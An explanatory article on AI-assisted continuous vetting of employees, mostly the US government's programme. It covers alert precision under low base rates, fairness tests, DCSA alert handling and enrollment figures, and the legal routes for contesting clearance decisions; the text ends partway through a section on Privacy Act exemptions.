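# AI-driven continuous vetting of employees: accuracy, fairness and privacy

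## What continuous vetting is and how its accuracy is measured

Continuous vetting means repeatedly checking people after an employer has hired them or a government has cleared them to handle secrets. Software searches criminal, financial, online or workplace data at short intervals and sends a human reviewer anything that looks relevant. Each item it sends, called an alert, is a new record or score and not yet a finding of wrongdoing. The United States government runs the best-known programme. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13764* (2017) defined continuous vetting as reviewing a person's background "at any time" to determine whether the person still meets the requirements. Older American texts often use the term "continuous evaluation" instead, which in the order means automated record checks on people with clearances or sensitive posts. Companies sell similar services to private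 employers.

A hiring check happens once, and a clean result goes out of date. The US Defense Department used to repeat background checks on roughly 4 million clearance holders every five to ten years, so a disqualifying event could go unnoticed for years, as Military Times reported in *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). In one case that an official described to reporters, an automated search found a fugitive warrant for attempted murder and assault five and a half years before the next check was due. Because officials choose which cases to describe, this one shows how early an alert can come but not how often alerts are right.

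Productivity tracking measures how much work people do, while continuous vetting assesses whether an organisation should go on trusting them. Cathy Bussewitz's *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, describes warehouse scanners that monitored the pace of inspections and a pharmacist whose employer timed her appointments. Tracking and vetting can share data, though. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers can now build "dossiers" and use them to try to predict what employees will do.

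### From a record to a decision

Most vetting systems follow roughly the same chain of steps, whatever data they start from:

1. The system collects data, such as arrest and court records, credit files, public posts, or logs of activity on company computers.
2. It matches each record to the right person. Machine-learning models can help by estimating how likely it is that two entries with slightly different names or addresses describe one individual.
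3. It scores or filters the matched data. A fixed rule ("any new felony charge") may be enough. For posts and messages, text classifiers sort the language into categories such as threats. For computer logs, anomaly detection compares a person's activity with that person's own past or with colleagues' activity.
4. It raises an alert on whatever meets the rule or passes the threshold.
5. A human reviews the alert, perhaps starting from a summary that a language model has written.
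6. Someone acts or decides not to. The action may be a conversation, closer monitoring, loss of access or dismissal.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets clearance holders for the US government, divides the process into four stages: alert, assessment, investigation and determination (DCSA, 2022). Staff first assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, then gather facts. In the last stage, also called adjudication, an official decides under written guidelines whether the person keeps a clearance or post. According to its *Continuous Vetting* page, DCSA may work with the person to mitigate the problem, or may suspend or revoke the clearance.

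An alert can be wrong in two ways. Step two may attach a stranger's arrest to an employee, which a reviewer can usually discover from the court file. Or the arrest may belong to the right person but be no help in predicting whether that person will leak documents or steal. Checking the record cannot reveal this second kind of error. Measuring how well an alert predicts misconduct requires some arithmetic.

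### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 employees, 10 of whom will do serious harm this year. The base rate, the share of all employees who will do serious harm, is one in 10,000. A vetting system catches 90% of the 10, which is very good, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless employees. That 1% is the false-positive rate.

The system flags 9 of the 10 true cases and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless employees. Of 1,009 people with a flag, 9 are true cases, so precision (the share of flagged people who are true cases) is 0.9%. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-positive rate *f*:

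precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, nearly everything depends on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add one true case to the pile of 1,009. Cutting the false-positive rate changes the picture much more:

| False-positive rate | Harmless people flagged | True cases flagged | Precision | Correlation of flag with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 0.09 |
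| 0.1% | about 100 | 9 | 8% | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9 | 47% | 0.65 |

The last column shows predictive validity, which is how well a measure taken now forecasts a later outcome. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect forecast. A system that catches nine of ten offenders can still have a correlation of only 0.09 with the harm, because the harm is rare. Overall accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, since a system that flags nobody is right about 99.99% of these employees.

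A single score can also mislead in tests of language models. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models on 381 ordinary computer logs and four that showed a threat. Flagging nothing would have been 99% accurate, while the models' average precision was 9.4% and 2.3%. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated company data, two models tied at 0.80 on F1, a score that combines precision with the catch rate, but their false-positive rates were 2.1% and 81.3%.

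The 1% in the example is a yearly figure, but a continuous system runs far more often. If each monthly run wrongly flagged a new random 1% of harmless staff, about 11% of them would have at least one false alert within a year. In practice, errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with common names, which reduces the number of people affected but makes life harder for those few.

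The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, did this arithmetic for lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees of national security organisations, 10 of them spies, and a test that would rate a random spy as more suspicious than a random innocent employee 90% of the time. This test was more accurate than the Council expected polygraphs to be in the field. Even so, between 95% and 99.5% of the people who failed would be innocent of spying, depending on the threshold. With the threshold set to catch eight of the ten spies, about 200 innocent people would fail for each spy caught.

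The Council also found that the base rate affects that ratio far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test does. When half of the suspects in a criminal case are guilty, a weaker test that catches only half of the guilty has a precision of 81%. In a workforce with one offender per thousand, the same test has a precision of 0.4%. The Council applied its conclusions to any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy, which includes software.

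### How rare the harm is

One in 10,000 is almost certainly too high a guess for espionage. The best public count comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research body. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Katherine Herbig (2017) found 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences in that period. Of these, 67 began in 1990 or later, which is between two and three a year. This broad count includes leaks, breaches of export controls, people who defected or died before trial, and some who never held a clearance.

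That is about one new case a year per 1.5 million people, based on the roughly 4 million clearance holders in the Defense Department alone. The comparison is rough because spies can stay active for years (Walker lasted 20), so more are active at any moment than start in a given year, and because Herbig expects that other cases remain secret or undiscovered. Even if the true number were ten times higher, a system with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 40,000 people to find about two dozen spies.

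But few employers vet only for spies, and lesser misconduct is much more common. The National Research Council thought that unauthorised disclosure of secrets, including "pillow talk", was probably far more frequent than espionage. In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) trained machine-learning models on Chicago police records from 2010 to 2018, covering 12,000 to 13,000 officers a year. Over two years, 1.9% of officers had on-duty misconduct and 5% had off-duty misconduct, such as domestic incidents or altercations. The on-duty rate is 190 times the base rate in the worked example.

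The officers in the top 1% by predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have on-duty misconduct and 6.2 times as likely to have off-duty misconduct. Multiplying by the average rates gives a precision of about 13% and 31%, respectively. Both are far above 0.9%, but about seven in eight of the officers ranked riskiest for on-duty misconduct had none on record in the period. The top 5% accounted for only about 22% of on-duty misconduct, so most of it came from officers the model ranked lower. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024), the three researchers' own centre, called the accuracy "far from perfect".

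Whether 13% is good enough depends on what the employer does after a flag. At a precision of 0.9%, there are 111 false flags for each true one, so acting on every flag is justified only if preventing one harm does more good than treating 111 harmless people that way does damage. Few harms are large enough to justify dismissing everyone flagged, but many would justify a twenty-minute conversation with each person. Stoddard and colleagues considered a milder action than dismissal, which was training. They calculated that choosing police officers for training by their number of past complaints alone, rather than at random, would save the government money if the training cut misconduct by a fifth.

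Human review can also raise precision. Suppose a reviewer clears 95% of the 1,000 harmless people in the example and keeps 90% of the true cases. About 8 true cases and 50 false ones remain, a precision of 14%. This works only if the reviewer has a different kind of evidence. A reviewer who only rereads the system's summary will tend to repeat its mistakes. Even a mild response has drawbacks when thousands of people receive it. The National Research Council listed investigators' time, lower morale, and good recruits who stay away.

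### Unequal effects

A vetting system can perform well on average and still harm one group much more than others. Adverse impact, which American courts also call "disparate impact", is a markedly worse outcome for one protected group under a rule that appears neutral. The usual American test is the four-fifths rule, from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies issued in 1978. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer re-vets 100 people from each of two ethnic groups, and 90 of the first group and 68 of the second keep their access. The second group's rate is about 76% of the first's, which is below the 80% threshold.

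The rule works poorly for vetting because nearly everyone passes. If 1% of one group and 3% of another lose their access, the pass rates are 99% and 97%. Their ratio is 0.98, well above the rule's threshold, even though people in the second group lose access three times as often. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. If each group has 10,000 people, chance is very unlikely to explain 300 losses in one and 100 in the other, but it could explain three losses and one in groups of 100.

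The guidelines treat adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure, for example with data showing that it predicts important elements of job performance. The guidelines' legal standing is now weak. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional, and the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, then removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC has sent its own proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final step in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The ratio is still a useful measure, whatever its legal force.

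Statisticians also test for calibration, which means that people with the same score later have the same rate of misconduct, whatever their group. The Chicago models passed that test across racial and ethnic groups. But the test compares scores with recorded misconduct. If investigators record misconduct more readily against one group, a model can be well calibrated to the records and still be wrong about how people actually behaved.

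### Missing outcomes

Records of confirmed misconduct are sparse. Chicago received an average of 2,915 on-duty complaints a year, and investigators sustained 3.1% of them, or about 90. Some of the rest were surely baseless and some were true but unproven, and the data don't show which were which. Stoddard and colleagues could partly check whether this undermines predictions, because the share of sustained complaints rose after 2016, which suggests better investigation. Models trained on the poorer earlier data still predicted misconduct in the later period.

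Offenders whom nobody catches are a deeper problem, because the data records them as harmless. Successive editions of the espionage count listed 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2017, and some of the late additions, including Marta Velazquez, had spied long before. Anyone training a model on the 2008 list would have labelled these people as loyal. Missed offenders also make the system look more accurate than it is. If the organisation in the worked example had 10 further offenders whom neither the software nor anyone else noticed, the true catch rate would be 45%, but its records would still show 90%.

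Intervention distorts the figures in the other direction, making alerts look less accurate when they help prevent harm. Suppose that managers talk to all nine of the true cases and that five of them, as a result, never do the harm. Those five are then counted as false positives, and precision falls from 0.9% to 0.4%. If the employer dismisses people instead, nobody learns what they would have done. Counting each dismissal as a correct prediction then treats the system's own alert as evidence that the alert was right.

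Part of the remedy is to run a new system for a year, storing its flags without showing them to anyone, and to investigate a random sample of the people it did not flag. During that year, nobody would act on the flags, even though some of the flagged people may be about to do harm. The random sample would also have to be large. At a base rate of one in 10,000, an employer would have to investigate 10,000 randomly chosen people to expect to find one offender.

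## The United States government's continuous vetting programme

### Why the government gave up periodic checks

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a secret clearance, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him twice since the Navy cleared him in 2008, once after he fired a gun through the ceiling of his apartment. The government repeated background checks on holders of secret clearances only every ten years, so his next check was still several years away.

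An automated search of arrest records would have found both arrests. It would probably have missed the most alarming sign. About six weeks before the shooting, Alexis told police in Newport, Rhode Island, that he was hearing voices. The police did not arrest him, and his employer knew about the episode but did not tell the Navy.

*Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014), a review of government vetting ordered by President Obama, recommended continuous evaluation and cited an Army pilot in support. The Army had checked 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors using the Automated Continuous Evaluation System, software from a Pentagon research centre. The search found unreported derogatory information about 21.7% of them, or about 730 people, that had arisen since their last investigation. The Army suspended or revoked the access of 99 people, whose problems included debts,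 domestic abuse and drug abuse.

So about one in seven of the people with new information lost their access, at least temporarily. This is probably the closest available public measure of the precision of government vetting alerts, but it measures the Army's decisions, not harm. Judging the software properly would also require following up the roughly 2,600 people whose searches came back clean.

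The government also wanted to save labour. At a July 2024 hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, printed as *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2026), the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, recalled that the backlog of investigations had once reached about 750,000 and that a top-secret clearance took about two years. He expected automated checks to need far less staff than reinvestigating everyone every five years.

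In January 2018 the Director of National Intelligence issued Security Executive Agent Directive 6, which required agencies to run automated checks on clearance holders between scheduled reinvestigations. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a wider reform that began the same year, has since replaced nearly all of those reinvestigations. Four senior officials oversee the reform through the Performance Accountability Council.

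### What happens to an alert

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the largest continuous vetting service. Its director told senators in 2024 that the agency was continuously vetting 3.8 million people, including staff of 44 agencies outside the Defense Department. The intelligence agencies run a separate system that uses many of the same data sources.

The federal requirements cover seven kinds of data: criminal records, terrorism records, foreign travel, reports of suspicious financial activity, credit reports, public records such as bankruptcies, and records of earlier clearance decisions. A separate directive covers searches of public social media.

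Suppose police arrest an engineer at a defence contractor for drunk driving. They take fingerprints, which reach the FBI through the state's records bureau. If DCSA has enrolled the engineer in the FBI's Rap Back service, the FBI matches the new prints to the set it already holds and notifies DCSA. A fingerprint match makes it unlikely that a stranger's arrest ends up in the engineer's file. Without Rap Back, DCSA has to search by name, birth date and similar details, which can more easily lead to mix-ups between people.

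Many contractors are not yet in Rap Back. DCSA explained its plan for enrolling them at a March 2026 meeting between officials and companies that handle government secrets. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), DCSA would start with people whose fingerprints had been on file since May 2018, then add those with prints on file since June 2010, and then everyone else. The first two groups would cost companies nothing, and DCSA was still looking for ways to limit the cost of the third.

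When the notice arrives, a DCSA analyst checks that it concerns the right person and contains new information. Clearance holders must report their own arrests, so the engineer may have already told DCSA. If so, the alert confirms that the engineer was honest and rarely calls for further work.

If the arrest was not already known, someone has to ask the engineer about it. The company's facility security officer, who is responsible for protecting secrets there, often helps the engineer reply. Good officers encourage people to include mitigating facts, such as completed treatment, which can shorten the investigation or make it unnecessary. In 2026 DCSA opened an online portal where employees report incidents directly. One participant in the March meeting objected that the portal removes security officers from the process and would leave DCSA with incomplete information.

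When the engineer's answer does not settle the matter, investigators collect court papers or conduct interviews. The Department of Energy now opens a full reinvestigation only if its staff cannot otherwise resolve an alert or a self-report. As a result, its decisions on top-secret reinvestigations of contractors fell from 307 in the first quarter of 2025 to 44 in the last. A department official told the committee that the remaining cases take longer on average. That makes sense if only the difficult ones are left.

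Finally, an adjudicator considers how serious and how recent the conduct was and what the engineer has done about it. A single drunk-driving arrest, promptly reported, would not usually end a clearance. If the adjudicator proposes to revoke the clearance, the engineer can contest the reasons before a final decision. The director of the Defense Department's hearings office told the committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, but he gave no such figure for alerts.

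### What AI decides

DCSA has disclosed very little about its use of AI. The fullest recent account comes from Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at the agency, who spoke on a conference panel in June 2026. According to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, Nehmer described using AI to make many "little tiny decisions" and then give a human analyst a package of evidence. The analyst should be able to reach the same conclusion from it as a senior colleague would. Nehmer expected this to cut parts of the process from months to hours.

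Nehmer was describing an aim for clearance reviews of both people and companies. He did not name the AI systems involved or say whether DCSA uses them on continuous vetting alerts. Suitable decisions might include whether a court record belongs to a given person or whether entries in two databases refer to the same debt. DCSA has not published a list of such decisions or an error rate for any of them.

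Splitting the work into small decisions lets testers check each kind of decision against cases with known answers. But if a package rests on 20 decisions, each right 99% of the time and independent of the others, all 20 will be right in only 82% of packages. Not every mistake would change the outcome, and an analyst may catch those that do. Mistakes are harder to catch if the package leaves out the records that the software set aside, because the analyst then has no reason to look for those records.

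The government has said more about an older kind of automation, called eVetting, which closes simple cases under fixed rules without manual review. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* covering July to December 2025, eVetting produced more than 102,000 favourable decisions at 34 agencies during 2025. The council estimated that this saved 4.2 million days of waiting, or about 41 days per case. It counted only favourable decisions, which suggests that a human must still make any decision to refuse someone. If so, a software error could not by itself make anyone lose a job, though it could let a risky person through.

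### Who is enrolled in 2026

At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, though it is still completing those that agencies had already ordered. The number agencies scheduled had already fallen from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's latest *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*.

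DCSA (2026) told contractors in May that their cleared staff no longer need reinvestigations but must still update their personal history questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance. The answers can cover matters that appear in no database, such as a new relationship with a foreign official. Investigators no longer interview colleagues and neighbours routinely, but only when an alert or an answer gives them a reason to.

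The council's figures for the end of June, with its plans, were as follows:

| Group | Position in June 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance holders and others in national-security posts | Already enrolled | Continue |
| "Public trust" posts without access to secrets | 54% enrolled | Mostly complete by the end of 2026 |
| Low-risk posts | Not yet started | Begin between July and September 2027 |
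| Whole vetted workforce | 78% enrolled | Complete by September 2028 |

Public trust posts are jobs in which misconduct could do serious damage even though the person sees no secrets, such as handling tax records or benefit payments. The council's chart shows that the share of people in these posts who were enrolled doubled from 27% in the third quarter of 2025 to 54% in the second quarter of 2026, although the council describes this as "modest growth over the last year". Most of the increase came in the last three months, when the share rose from 35% to 54%. The share for the whole workforce rose only from 72% to 78% over the same period.

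Even so, the public trust group is late. The original deadline for enrolling all of it was September 2025. Some of the next improvement will also be arithmetic. The council has asked agencies to recount their public trust staff after the recent cuts to the federal workforce, and it expects a lower total. If an agency has enrolled 540 of 1,000 people and then finds that it employs only 900, its share rises from 54% to 60% without anyone new being enrolled. (This assumes that the people who left were not among the 540.)

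The council rated its own progress on the goal of managing risk as "Poor", down from "Fair" two quarters earlier. It defines "Poor" as falling significantly short of performance targets or delivery milestones. It attributed the rating to delays in improving the continuous vetting service. For instance, public trust staff were supposed to start moving to a fuller version of the service in March 2026 and finish by December.

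The National Background Investigation Services, the computer system meant to support the whole reform, was due in 2019 at a cost of $700 million. Warner said that by July 2024 the government had spent $850 million on it and about as much on keeping the old systems running. Officials could not tell the senators when it would be finished. Defense officials said at the hearing that DCSA had underestimated the technical difficulty and lacked people with the right skills.

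The "Poor" rating therefore concerns late delivery. Neither it nor a "Good" rating would show whether the alerts are accurate, because the indicators the council publishes under this goal count the people enrolled, and its milestones record when services become available.

### How many alerts there are

The council put the programme-wide average at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people per quarter in late 2025. At that rate, the 3.8 million people whom DCSA was vetting in 2024 would generate about 43,000 alerts a quarter, or 170,000 a year.

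Since Herbig counted only two or three new spies a year, almost every alert must concern something else, and the programme makes more sense as a way of finding arrests, debts and similar troubles among staff. Those troubles may or may not predict serious harm, and the evidence on credit records in particular is disputed. But a supervisor may have good reason to learn of an employee's arrest for assault even if it is no evidence of spying.

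The Department of Homeland Security reported far more alerts than the programme's average would suggest. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) summarised figures that agencies gave the industrial security committee in September. Homeland Security had handled more than 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It classed 92% of them as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000, as high.

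These numbers are hard to reconcile with those the department supplied for the March meeting. It then had 210,417 people enrolled at one level of service and 126,375 at a fuller level, so at most about 337,000 people. Half a million alerts would be about 1.5 for every enrolled person in three months, roughly 130 times the programme's average. A chart in the March slides that breaks alerts down by agency within the department shows only about 15,000 in total. The chart does not state the period, and a label may be missing, but neither is likely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

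New enrolments could account for part of it. The first search on a newly enrolled person can return years of old records, and the department had agreed to enrol more people. The September figure may also have counted every raw record the system returned, most of which software or clerks could close quickly, while the March chart counted only alerts that needed a decision. The review times fit that explanation. In March, the department's agencies took an average of 15 to 71 days to adjudicate an alert, so even the fastest agency was slower than the September average of 13 days. One of the totals may also be wrong.

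The difference affects estimates of the burden. On the March figures, with 93% of alerts apparently low risk, about 1,000 alerts were above low risk, compared with 40,000 on the September figures.

A low-risk alert may be an accurate record of something minor, like a small unpaid bill, but it still takes time to review. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 460,000 low-risk alerts, the department would need about 150 full-time reviewers just to clear them. If software closes most of them, the cost is much lower, but the software is then making the decisions, so its error rate matters.

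Alerts also create follow-up work for investigators, which offsets some of the labour that the government saved by dropping reinvestigations. The number of unfinished background investigations at DCSA rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council attributed this to higher demand, "including investigative follow-up on continuous vetting alerts". It did not say how much of the rise came from alerts, and DCSA officials told the September meeting that the main cause was new applicants.

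### People held back by open alerts

An open alert can affect an employee's career before anyone has decided what it means. LaToya Coleman, who runs enterprise security at the contractor MANTECH, told the September meeting that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. These employees keep their current jobs and clearances, but when they try to join another contract, the receiving programme sees an open issue and the transfer stops.

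Officials knew of the problem by 2024, when Stacey Dixon, then the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told the senators that a new alert could delay someone's move between agencies.

DCSA and the contractors have not agreed on a time limit for resolving alerts, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. DCSA said it has trouble reaching some of the people flagged, who may have changed employers or left trusted work. Contractors replied that many of them are still in their jobs and that the company's security officer would know how to find them. They asked DCSA to involve the officer earlier and to publish the types of alert and how long each takes to resolve. DCSA officials agreed to consider this and to develop better measures.

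Nobody has published the number of people affected, but it can be roughly estimated. Contractors make up about a quarter of the people in DCSA's service. Jamison gives their number as 948,000 and ClearanceJobs as 984,000; one of them has probably swapped two digits, but the difference hardly affects the estimate. At the programme's average rate, 948,000 contractors would generate about 10,700 actionable alerts a quarter, or 118 a day. The number of alerts open at any moment is the number of new alerts a day multiplied by the average number of days taken to close one. If DCSA's times resembled those of Homeland Security's agencies in March, between 15 and 71 days, roughly 1,800 to 8,400 contractor alerts would be open at once, though only some of the contractors concerned would be trying to change jobs.

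Averages also hide the slow cases that contractors complain about. Until this year the council left out the slowest tenth of investigations when it reported how long they took. For initial investigations for high-risk posts in the second quarter of 2026, the average was 67 days by that method and 82 days with every case included. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days, more than three times as long as the rest. Homeland Security's 13-day average for alerts could hide a similar group of people who waited months.

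An alert that needs a formal decision may also have to wait behind new applicants. In March, DCSA had about 12,000 contractor cases waiting for adjudication. By September, the average top-secret application from a contractor spent 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication.

A time limit would help, but it would have to allow for cases that depend on an outside event. If the engineer's trial is six months away, DCSA cannot responsibly close the alert in thirty days. It could still tell the receiving programme what the alert concerns and let the programme decide whether a pending drunk-driving charge is a reason to turn the engineer away. That would spare some people the wait, but it would also reveal an unproven charge to more people.

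### Whether alerts find problems sooner

Milancy Harris, a senior Defense Department official, told the senators in 2024 that the department was identifying worrying behaviour "significantly sooner" than it had through reinvestigations. The council later reported DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier on average for people in high-risk posts and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk posts.

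Continuous vetting will almost certainly find an arrest sooner than a check every five or ten years, and much of the estimated gain comes simply from checking more often. An event at a random point in a five-year cycle goes unchecked for two and a half years on average, and one in a ten-year cycle for five years. DCSA's estimates are somewhat higher, perhaps because reinvestigations often ran late. The council published them without a sample size or a method, so they are difficult to assess further.

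The estimate would also be about the same if most of the problems were trivial, because it measures how early a detected event is found, not how serious it is. It excludes what interviews used to find. A neighbour might have told an investigator about heavy drinking that never led to an arrest, as Newport's police could have told one about Alexis. Continuous vetting has no record to search in such a case. Self-reports and tips from colleagues may supply this information, but the old system had those too.

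The government probably holds the data for a better comparison. During the changeover, some people were reinvestigated while already under automated checks. For that group, analysts could count what each method found that the other missed, and how many of those extra findings led to a loss of access. If the automated checks caught nearly everything important, that would support retiring reinvestigations. If a large share of serious cases came up only in interviews, that would be a reason to keep some interviews, perhaps for a random sample of staff.

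In *Plans Needed to Fully Implement and Oversee Continuous Evaluation of Clearance Holders* (2017), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no plans to measure the performance of continuous evaluation, and recommended that agencies track and report that performance. In December 2025, the auditors reported on the figures that the Director's office collects on the speed of vetting. According to the council's summary, 86% of the agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate, and a third was off by more than 20%.

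That audit dealt with how long vetting takes, which should be among the easiest things to record. Measuring whether an alert was right is harder. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has said it will strengthen its data practices and clarify each agency's responsibilities. This should make the published figures on delays more reliable, but it will not produce figures on accuracy unless someone decides to collect them.

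The most useful missing figures are how many alerts DCSA closes as mistaken or already reported, how many lead to a warning or a condition, and how many end in a lost clearance. Outsiders could use them to update the Army's figure of one in seven, which is more than a decade old. To show how often the programme misses a threat, DCSA could also publish how many of the clearance holders later convicted of a serious offence against the government had raised an alert beforehand. There would be few such cases in any year, but the programme exists to prevent them.

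DCSA could publish some of this with little effort. It must already record how it closes each alert, and totals by type and outcome would identify nobody. Companies have been asking for such counts, and at the March meeting one participant asked whether DCSA would also start reporting how often it denies clearances to applicants. The minutes, certified three months later, list the question as still unanswered.

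## Contesting a vetting decision in federal employment, and evidence of bias

A flagged person's options for contesting a decision depend on who employs them and whether the government wants to take away their clearance or their federal job. These are separate decisions under separate rules, although one arrest can lead to both. Contractors, like the engineer in the earlier example, have the strongest rights to contest a clearance decision.

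### The statement of reasons and the hearing

Before the government can revoke the engineer's clearance, it must send a statement of reasons that lists each allegation under the relevant federal guideline, such as the one on alcohol consumption. The engineer admits or denies each allegation and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which reports to the Defense Department's general counsel, not to DCSA.

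At the hearing, a government lawyer must produce evidence for any allegation that the engineer denies. The engineer can cross-examine the government's witnesses and present evidence, such as proof of completed treatment. But the engineer must ultimately persuade the judge that keeping the clearance is clearly consistent with national security, so any remaining doubt counts against the engineer. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to a board that accepts no new evidence.

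Contractors have these rights because of William Greene, an aeronautics executive who lost his clearance and his job over statements from informants he never saw. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither the President nor Congress had authorised a procedure without confrontation and cross-examination. It did not decide whether such a procedure would be constitutional. President Eisenhower then created the contractors' hearing by executive order in 1960.

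Soldiers and civil servants also receive written reasons and can reply, see the unclassified evidence and appeal to a panel. They can appear before a DOHA judge, but under the traditional procedure the judge only recommends an outcome, and they have no general right to cross-examine witnesses. DOHA's director said in March 2026 that the department was still working to give them the protections contractors have had for 65 years, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The lack of a right to cross-examine matters most when an allegation comes from a colleague's tip. If it comes from a court database, there may be no witness to question, and the employee mainly needs to see the record.

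### What the hearing office's figures measure

DOHA's lawyers review statements of reasons for factual and legal accuracy. Over the previous year they reviewed 1,024 and rejected 90 (8.8%) as inaccurate. An adjudicator had normally already examined these cases, so the error rate suggests that the review is worth having.

The error rate of alerts could be higher or lower. Analysts discard obvious mistakes long before anyone drafts a statement, so raw alerts probably contain more of them. But some of the 90 may have had legal faults, such as an allegation under the wrong guideline, while the underlying record was correct. Some will also have concerned new applicants, whom no alert had flagged. The other 934 statements may also contain errors, because a lawyer who compares a draft with the file cannot find errors in the file itself.

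The other figure, that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, is even less informative about alerts. Suppose one system flags 20 people in 1,000, all correctly, and all 20 lose their clearances. A second system flags 500 people in 1,000. Reviewers later clear 480 who were flagged by mistake, and the other 20 lose their clearances. Under both systems, 98% of people have a favourable outcome.

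At the programme's average rate, contractors would generate about 43,000 actionable alerts a year. Even if all 1,024 statements had started with a different contractor's alert, only about one alert in 42 would have led to a statement. The great majority of alerts therefore seem to end without a formal attempt to remove the clearance. Presumably some of those alerts were mistaken and others were accurate but minor, but the published figures do not separate the two.

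### What courts will review

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy submarine base in Washington state, in a job that required a security clearance. The Navy denied him the clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and then dismissed him because he lacked it. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that when the Merit Systems Protection Board reviews a dismissal based on a denied or revoked security clearance, it has no authority to review the substance of the clearance decision. The board can still check whether the agency really denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the agency followed the required procedures, and whether a transfer to a non-sensitive job was feasible.

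Strictly speaking, the holding applies to the board, not the courts. But the Supreme Court reasoned that predicting who might betray secrets is up to the executive branch, and lower courts have since refused to review the merits of such decisions. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, extended the rule to "sensitive" posts that don't require access to classified information. Courts have been more willing to hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring them because Congress had not clearly ruled them out.

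*Egan* also blocks most discrimination claims about clearances. In *Ryan v. Reno* (1999), the government withdrew job offers from applicants who had lived in Ireland because it could not complete their background checks. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the applicants could not sue for national-origin discrimination over the denial of a clearance.

The same court allowed an exception in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a case about colleagues who had reported an FBI employee to the bureau's security division. An employee can sue over such a report if the people who made it had a discriminatory or retaliatory motive and knew the information was false. This exception is hard to apply to automated alerts because software can produce a false report without anyone knowing it is false, for example by attributing a stranger's arrest to an employee with a common Korean surname.

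In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court also considered how much the government may ask in a background check. Twenty-eight contract employees at a NASA laboratory objected to questions about treatment for drug use and to open-ended questions sent to their references. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects a right to informational privacy. It held that the challenged questions did not violate any such right, because they were reasonable and the Privacy Act protected the answers from public disclosure.

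The case therefore left open whether there is a right to informational privacy. The questions were part of an ordinary background check, so the Court had no reason to consider searches that continue throughout a career. A court could distinguish continuous vetting on that ground, but the government would point out that the Court did not require it to use the least intrusive method.

### The Privacy Act

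The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see federal records about themselves and ask for corrections. Agencies must keep the records they use to make decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to them. The act also restricts the records agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, though public employees' free-speech protection comes mainly from the Constitution.

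Several exemptions affect vetting files:

- Agencies may withhold material gathered solely to judge someone's fitness for federal work or access to secrets, but only where releasing it would reveal a source to whom the government had promised confidentiality.
- They may withhold properly classified material.
- Bodies whose main function is criminal law enforcement may exempt many of their files from most of the act, including the duty of accuracy.

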